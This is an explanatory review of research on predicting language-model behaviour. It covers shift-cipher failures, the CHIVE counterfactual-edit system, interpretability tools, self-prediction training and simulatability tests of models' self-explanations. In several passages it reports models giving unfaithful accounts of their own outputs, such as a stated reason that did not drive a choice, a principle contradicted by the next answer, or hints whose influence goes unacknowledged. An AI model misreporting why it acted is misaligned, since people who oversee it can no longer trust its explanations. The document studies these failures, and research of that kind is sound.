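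In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, and worked out which tasks this should make hard. One of their test cases was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". People in online forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no more complicated, but rot-13 is more than 100 times as common online.

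A program that had learned the general method would decode both equally well. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would not, and derived the prediction from Bayes' theorem. The most probable decoding of a message is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor is how probable the coded message is if a given sentence is the answer. For a perfect decoder, it is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second factor, how common the sentence is in general, makes no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it estimates the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence, which contains "chanted", and at 0.05 for the same sentence with "changed". If the version with "changed" is 100 times as common, the product of the two factors is more than five times as large for that version, and the model outputs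 the wrong word. The model has had less training on rare ciphers, so its estimates should be worse for them.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models at temperature 0 in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts online, but fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. It decoded one sentence correctly from rot-13 but turned the same sentence in rot-12 into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Claude 3 handled some rare shifts, although it also did best at 13. Gemini 1.0 failed at all of them.

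Testing all 25 shifts also provides evidence against two other explanations. Rot-13 might be easier because applying it twice restores the original text, but GPT-4 also did well on shifts of 1 and 3, which lack this property. Small shifts might be easier because they require less counting, but GPT-4 failed at a shift of 2. The frequency of each shift online fits the results better than either explanation.

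The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly in 51% of cases when the answer was an ordinary sentence and in 13% when it was a jumble of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a common sentence with an unlikely one, GPT-4 restored the common version more often than it gave the right answer. The "chanted" sentence was one of these cases.

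GPT-4 was worse at encoding text in rot-13 than at decoding it, and encoded only 21% of ordinary sentences correctly. Moving 13 steps forward or back from a letter leads to the same letter, so if accuracy depended on the difficulty of the substitutions, the two scores would be equal. The theory of McCoy and colleagues predicts the gap, because the output of encoding is gibberish and therefore improbable.

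#### Later models

These percentages are out of date, because better prompts soon raised the scores. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4, which scored zero on most shifts with a standard prompt, averaged 32% when prompted to write out its reasoning. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare ciphers are harder for language models than common ones, and they used plain prompts because the comparison required no more than treating both kinds of cipher the same way.

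Reasoning models then closed most of the gap between rot-12 and rot-13. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the answers were ordinary sentences. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so they also tested less probable answers, and on these the model was again more accurate with rot-13. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote far more reasoning for rot-12 than for rot-13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same.

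Later evidence is patchier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which presents a method for generating task instructions, reports larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones, perhaps because the instructions include how to continue past the end of the alphabet. The method also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. In an informal test by Invent with Python (2026), a programming website, newer chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek decoded a rot-13 message without being told that it was in code. But the test used only one message, in the most common shift, so it doesn't show how the models handle rare shifts.

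The rule that GPT-4 fails at 22 of the 25 shifts was precise, but it applied to only one model with one kind of prompt. The looser rule that rare shifts are harder than common ones applies more widely because it predicts less. It still held for o1-preview, provided the test was difficult enough.

### Automating the search with CHIVE

McCoy and colleagues needed a theory to tell them which prompts to compare. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead search for surprising outputs in ordinary conversations and then look for their causes. Their system, CHIVE, uses counterfactual prompts, which are prompts edited in one respect to see whether an output pattern changes. It works in four steps:

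1. CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It samples 30 responses to each prompt at temperature 1.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. If the rating is at least 3 and the unexpected pattern occurs in at least 30% of the responses, the investigator writes a yes-or-no question that detects the pattern.
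3. The investigator proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. CHIVE samples a new batch of responses after each edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation, from 1 to 10. For the data used in evaluations, CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps explanations that reach 8.

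The yes-or-no question serves as $\phi$, the function that extracts the feature from the output. It stays fixed throughout an investigation, so the investigator can't redefine the pattern after a disappointing result.

Two of the steps depend on judgements that the system doesn't check. Screening took the most manual work because, with only a written guide, the investigator flagged patterns that were dull or too similar. Karvonen and colleagues revised the instructions and examples many times after reading what it flagged, so their sense of what is interesting shaped the results. The judge in the final step works separately from the investigation, but in the main runs it is the same model as the investigator and may miss the same errors. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, and their evaluations use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct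 answers.

#### An error about a random number

One investigation began with a 50-line animation program that a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain. The program contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses.

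The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the error, because the code treats `max` as a multiplier although the name suggests an upper limit. When the investigator renamed the two parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The table shows this result and those of the other edits.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
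| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename both, to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Rename both, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename both, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

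The results support the rule that a pair of names suggesting limits causes the error. They count against the idea that the surrounding program confuses Gemma, since the error was just as common without it. The last edit, which asked for bugs, is harder to interpret. The investigator used it to reject the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful, but it halved the error rate. Some of that decrease might come from responses that discussed other things, because the yes-or-no question counts a response that never mentions the range as free of the error.

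All the edits concern one function, so they don't establish that Gemma misreads other functions with misleading names. That broader behaviour would be more useful, but testing it would require new prompts.

CHIVE can also find causes that are missing from a model's written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When they varied the show's place in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses with the show at the top but only 4 of 30 with it at the end, so its place mattered far more than its fame.

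#### True and false claims

Karvonen and colleagues use the edits to test anything meant to help people predict a model. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of a pattern by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits with effects in between. Renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` gives a true claim, because it changed the error rate by 83 points. Adding the comment gives a false one, and the request for bugs falls in the excluded range.

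The gap between the thresholds makes labels less likely to be wrong by chance. Suppose a pattern occurs in half of all responses and an edit has no effect on it. The pattern's frequency in two batches of 30 responses will still differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time, but by 50 points or more less than once in 5,000 comparisons. Chance therefore excludes some usable edits from the test, but it hardly ever leads to a false claim being labelled true.

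The false claims are plausible because they come from causes that the investigator thought worth testing. Another model describes each edit without being given the edit's effect, so that the wording doesn't hint at the answer.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in investigator fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. A run on 4,714 evaluation prompts cost about $3,300. For training data, 28,330 cheaper investigations, which used 10 responses per batch instead of 30, cost about $26,000. The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

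#### What the filters remove

Three filters then remove claims that nobody could reasonably predict. The first removes claims with vague causes, such as a combination of story elements that leads a model to pick a certain name. The second repeats each edit in a new form and drops the claim if the effect doesn't recur. This removes unstable patterns, such as a heroine whose name changes from Sarah to Anna after almost any change to the prompt. The third removes claims based on edits that changed several things at once.

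For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing. Most of the others were dropped at the stage that removed vague causes and balanced true and false claims. More capable models produced fewer usable claims because fewer of their surprising outputs had a concrete cause.

The surviving cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a simple rule can explain a model's output. Each involves a surprising pattern that occurs often, has a cause somebody can state in a sentence, and responds strongly to a single edit. CHIVE shows that thousands of such patterns exist in ordinary use, but its data include hardly any rare patterns or patterns with many small causes.

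### Predicting edits with interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test three interpretability tools. All three read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations in ordinary language. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into a few active components, each with a short label.

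The predictor in the main test, Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one version it had only the conversation to go on, and in the others it could also use one of the tools up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

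The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
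| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved predictions over the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve each tool's instructions and settings, but this didn't help either.

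The predictor did take the tools' outputs into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four-fifths of these changes were to a prediction of no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

This is likely because the tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the output pattern, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal relationship for only three. They contained weaker clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these clues gave the predictor almost no information beyond what it could already infer from the conversation.

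In one example, such clues misled the predictor. Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. The name came from the default setting of another tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default eliminated the pattern.

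The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an auditor had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves traces of something absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, and that a tool can detect these traces. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part of the prompt matters.

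Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim with four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd output. They described each output, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, but the result suggests that thinking of the right cause is often easier than distinguishing it from other plausible causes.

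A simple edit can settle the questions in Karvonen and colleagues' test, so nobody needs a tool to answer them. They use the test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model gave a certain answer because it recognised that it was being tested.

### Training models to predict their own responses

In the second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to judge the claims. They added a question to the end of a conversation, asking whether a certain edit would change the model's response, and trained the model to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 such questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so its training data did not come from a stronger model.

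Both models then did much better on investigations that were not in the training data, for WildChat prompts as well as conversations from PETRI, an automated system that puts models in difficult ethical situations. On each set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, mainly where the cause was vague.

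The training also carried over to two tests with planted hints. In the opinion test, a user says whether they think a Reddit poster behaved badly, then asks the model for its view. In the exam test, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. In both tests, the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often each model said yes when the hint had changed its answer, followed by how often it did so when the hint had made little difference.

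| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model output "yes" almost regardless of the facts, and the large one almost always output "no". Training made the answers informative, but the large model still missed most cases where a hint had mattered. Its AUROC was better than its accuracy suggests, so part of the problem was that it output "yes" too rarely.

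#### Testing for privileged access

A model that predicts its own responses might use privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that no outside observer has. Or it might have learned from the training examples how it tends to respond, which any other predictor could also learn. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, and did the same with examples about Llama. If privileged access helped, each model should have predicted its own responses better than the other model predicted them.

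Neither trained model had an advantage in predicting itself, so there was no evidence of privileged access. Both are metamodels in the ordinary sense. The question is still open, because Li and colleagues (2026) had found an advantage for self-prediction in hint tests with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may appear in more varied tests only with more training data.

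#### Explanations in the model's own words

Answering yes or no is of limited use because someone else has to think of the edit. Karvonen and colleagues so also trained both models to explain their outputs in their own words and to propose edits that would confirm the explanation. In the hint tests, the large model's accuracy at judging whether to attribute its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the small model didn't improve.

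They then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and effects and were often wrong.

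## Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

Karvonen and colleagues judged a model's explanations by whether they helped other models predict its responses. This tests simulatability, which is how well a predictor (a person or another language model) can predict the model's outputs when given an explanation.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions of the test from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, the predictor predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output after an edit to the input. For the program that decides on loans, the predictor in a forward test might see 16 decisions with explanations and then predict the decision for a new applicant. In a counterfactual test, the predictor might see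 an explanation of why the program refused a 22-year-old and then predict what it would decide if the same applicant were 30.

Testing an explanation, like testing a rule, requires a baseline. Somebody who has never seen an explanation might predict most of the program's decisions by guessing what a sensible bank clerk would do. Researchers therefore also need to measure how accurate predictors are when they see everything except the explanation.

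An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME, for example, shows an estimated probability for the output, so people can read the model's decision from the explanation. People in a forward test must therefore see explanations for some inputs and predict the model's outputs for others.

### Students and small networks

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of small neural networks on two tasks. In one task, the networks classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, they predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

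In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples along with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, with explanations only in the second.

The networks were right on more than 80% of ordinary inputs, so a student could have predicted their outputs well by always giving the true answer. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was right on only half of them, and chose edits so that half changed the output. A student who always gave the true answer in the forward test would score 50%, as would one who always predicted "no change" in the counterfactual test.

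The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to a few words or census entries, and Anchor stated a condition under which the output would almost always stay the same. A prototype explanation showed a similar example that the network used as a reference for the class. The "decision boundary" method listed edits that would reverse the output, and a composite explanation combined all four.

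Before seeing any explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised their accuracy on census records by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. No other change was clearly different from zero, even with the composite explanation, which contained the most information. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result at their 5% level. But the intervals are wide, so some of the other explanations could still have helped.

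In one failure, the model gave a positive output for a review that called a film "bittersweet". The edited review said "teary" instead, among other changes, and the output became negative. Anchor's explanation, that reviews containing "bittersweet" get a positive output, doesn't cover the edited review because it lacks that word. After seeing explanations, the students made 13 predictions for this review, and only 7 were correct.

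### Language models explain their own answers

A language model can explain its answer when asked. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested such explanations using counterfactual simulation. They prompted language models to write follow-up questions, then measured how often a predictor who had read the explanation could tell how the model would answer them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) report that this study found models don't explain themselves consistently on edited inputs.

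Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this test measured predictors' accuracy only when they had the explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. They also object that some follow-up questions tested knowledge the explanations didn't cover. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, one needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

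Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of invented questions. Six of their seven data sets are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The predictor then predicts the model's answer for another patient in the table who differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. In total, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as predictors.

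#### Normalised gain

A predictor who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the normalised gain is

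$$\frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

The explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third. The reduction ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. This measure is unstable when the predictors are nearly perfect without explanations, because a rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% counts as a 25% reduction.

Random sampling also limits the normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B many times on the same questions and found that a predictor who always chose its most common answer would have a normalised gain of 78%. The actual gain from the explanations was 36%, slightly less than half of that maximum.

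#### Misleading explanations

The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, and for Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30%, so the predictors did better without that model's explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to let the car drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

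In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Some of them may have been wrong without it too.

#### Explanations from another model

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalised gain from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Models in all five families had some advantage in explaining themselves, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence of such access.

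The two tests aren't equivalent, because Karvonen and colleagues trained the rival predictor on thousands of the target model's responses, whereas the substitute explainers in this test only explained their own answers. A model's own explanation could therefore be better than a substitute's even if an observer could learn everything in it from the model's outputs. The substitutes' explanations also produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the useful information wasn't specific to the model.

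#### Stronger and weaker predictors

The gain also depended on which model was predicting. Qwen3-32B was right 65% of the time without explanations and gained 12 points with them, while Gemini 3 Flash was right 79% of the time without them and gained 5. Gemini's normalised gain, which accounts for its having less room to improve, was also lower, at about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. A general warning that many small edits don't change the answer might have produced some of the same improvement.

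### Human and model predictors

Testing language models as predictors is much cheaper than testing people, but the results for one may not hold for the other. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both as predictors on yes-or-no questions. They edited each question in several ways, for instance by replacing "car" with "sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" They also had language models write follow-up questions.

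When models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to some of the same questions, their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The change for people ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the follow-up questions were made, although Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently" improve accuracy.

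Some of the difference may come from how the model predictors were scored. They first had to decide whether they had enough information to infer the answer, while people had to guess every time, so some of the models' gain may come from attempting more predictions after reading an explanation. On the questions that people answered, a model predictor also agreed with the person only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would agree 50% of the time. So it would be risky to assume that an explanation that helps a language model also helps people.

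The explanations had a much larger effect on people's confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hase and Bansal had found a similar mismatch when they asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that students predicted better with the explanations they rated highly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation understandable, from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve a goal. Asking people whether they like an explanation measures only its plausibility.

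Hong and Roth also asked people to write down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They helped less when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led a person to abandon a correct prediction.

### Highlighted text and written reasoning

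*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares two kinds of explanation for a model's answers, feature attributions and rationales. A feature attribution identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Hong and Roth obtained theirs with the deletion method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues and turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A rationale is an account the model writes itself, either as reasoning before it answers or as a justification afterwards.

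Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages in a few words, or stated that the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
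|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Single words didn't help the predictor, probably because they lacked context. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the attributions in more fluent English didn't help much either.

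Reasoning isn't always more useful than justification, and the best form of explanation seems to depend on the task. In Hong and Roth's test with yes-or-no questions, the two were about equally useful. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long.

Much of the reasoning's contribution was information about the passage. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini at first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this added, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The same observation would have helped anyone trying to answer the question. Hong and Roth also used each model's reasoning to predict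 the other models. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the others, about three-quarters as much.

### Solving the task instead of using the explanation

Poché and colleagues argue that language models often predict a classifier's outputs by doing the classifier's task themselves. They repeated and extended ConSim, a forward simulation test that some of them published in 2025. The predictor reads a description of the task and, in some versions, 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The tasks include judging film reviews and identifying a person's profession from a short biography.

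As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts in the sample. Let $a$ be the share of predictions that match the classifier where it is right, and $e$ the share that match where it is wrong. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

A predictor that always gives the true answer has $a = 1$ and $e = 0$, and scores 0.5. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires $e$ to be at least 0.4, so the predictor must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Predictors scored above 0.7 on several data sets when they had only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, even though reproducing that many mistakes seems to require some knowledge of the classifier.

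A likely reason is that the predictor and the classifier make the same mistakes. If a surgeon's biography mostly describes seeing patients at a clinic, both may label it "physician". In other cases the label in the data set may be wrong, and both models may be right. Balancing the sample means the predictor gains nothing by guessing the data set's label, but it still has an advantage if the same texts mislead both models.

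When Poché and colleagues added explanations, most predictions stayed the same. Three of the four predictors improved a little, while Llama-3.1-8B mostly did worse. The quality of the explanation also made little difference. In one set of biographies, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another produced "Scholarship" and "Professor" and marked them as evidence against the class. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling predictors to imitate the classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

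The explanations may have contained little that was new to the predictors, so these results don't prove that the predictors ignored them. The gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors did worse without explanations and had more to learn from them.

#### Hidden class names

One version of ConSim is meant to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The predictor may recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to learn from the examples and explanations which label means "surgeon".

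Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates another shortcut, because a method can then rank highly by revealing them. They added an "explanation" that gives each class's real name as its main concept, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This gives no information about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than all the real explanation methods when the class names were hidden. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "teeth" and "D.D.S." also reveal which class is "dentist".

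#### Recommended controls

Poché and colleagues recommend several changes to such tests:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier were wrong on 80% of the texts, a predictor that always gave the true answer would score only 0.2.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and compare the real methods with it.
- Use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
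- Repeat the test on enough samples to report the size of the effects and whether they are statistically significant.
- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that the predictor can't easily solve them.

The predictors in that study had at most about 15 billion parameters and didn't write out their reasoning, so more capable models might make better use of explanations.

The shortcut of solving the task itself is less of a problem for the studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth. A predictor can do this with or without an explanation, so subtracting the accuracy without explanations removes most of the effect. But an explanation can also help the predictor solve the task, as the remark about the Office of Western Medicine did, and the subtraction doesn't remove that help. The tests with other models' explanations suggest that this help, or other information that isn't specific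 to one model, accounts for most of the gain.

### Fixed answers and open-ended text

In most of these studies, the predictor had to choose from a short list of possible outputs.

| Study | Output to predict | Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | One of two classes | Students |
| Mayne and colleagues | One of two answers | Five language models |
| Hong and Roth, self-explanations | Yes or no | People and two language models |
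| Hong and Roth, forms of explanation | A few words, or no answer | GPT-5-mini |
| Poché and colleagues | One of a few classes | Four language models |

Researchers have to choose a feature and a way of detecting it when they study open-ended text, but not when outputs are this short. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is an open problem. In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to longer outputs and, according to Poché and colleagues, found that explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. CHIVE comes closer to testing behaviours because each of its yes-or-no questions is about a single feature of ordinary chatbot responses.

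Each explanation in these studies also covers only a single answer, or a class in some of the ConSim prompts, and leaves the predictor to work out what it implies for other inputs, whereas a behaviour states the general rule directly. The comments that people wrote for Hong and Roth suggest that stating a general rule could be an advantage, since explanations helped most when they gave a criterion that also covered the new question. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations became less useful as the second record differed from the first in more features, so a good explanation of one answer may not be a rule that holds widely.

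Researchers could test a behaviour in the same way. To test the rule about surnames in summaries, they could give two groups of people 100 new articles and ask for the probability that each summary will contain a certain surname. Only one group would know the rule. Even without the rule, many people would probably guess that a summary names the main person in a story, so a rule that is right 90% of the time might improve their predictions very little. The rule about rare shift ciphers might help more, because few people would expect a model to decode a shift of 13 and fail at a shift of 12.

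## Why partial explanations suit generative models

A rule that helped people predict the surnames in a summary would still leave almost everything else about it unpredicted. Holtzman and colleagues expect most behaviours to predict only part of what a model produces, and they give several reasons for explaining generative models this way. Some of these reasons have held up better than others since 2023.

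### Random sampling

When a language model draws its tokens at random, no rule based on the prompt can predict the exact text, which is why there is an information ceiling. A rule can still predict what stays the same between runs. If the prompt asks for a bedtime story about a fox, the fox's name might change each time, but almost every story will contain a fox.

One objection is that an operator can remove the randomness, either by using greedy decoding or by restarting the random number generator from the same starting value, which reproduces the same draws. Holtzman and colleagues themselves count exact repeatability among the advantages of studying these models. Some fast computations vary slightly between runs, but researchers can prevent this by using slower ones.

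Without randomness, each prompt leads to exactly one text, so a complete rule is possible in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of the outputs for every ten-token prompt would need about $10^{47}$ entries. The only complete description anyone can store is the model itself, which Holtzman and colleagues reject as a degenerate explanation.

Fixing the decoding also changes the system under study. Reasoning models loop more at temperature 0, so an exact account of their outputs at that setting would misrepresent a chatbot that runs with some randomness.

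### More detail than a question needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's summaries of patient records will leave out drug allergies. The wording of a summary may carry hundreds of bits of information, but hardly any of them bear on this question. A rule that used the length of a record to predict these omissions would be more useful to the hospital than one that predicted the wording. Holtzman and colleagues describe the aim as using the simplest possible rules to predict the aspects of a text that people care about, such as whether it is factual.

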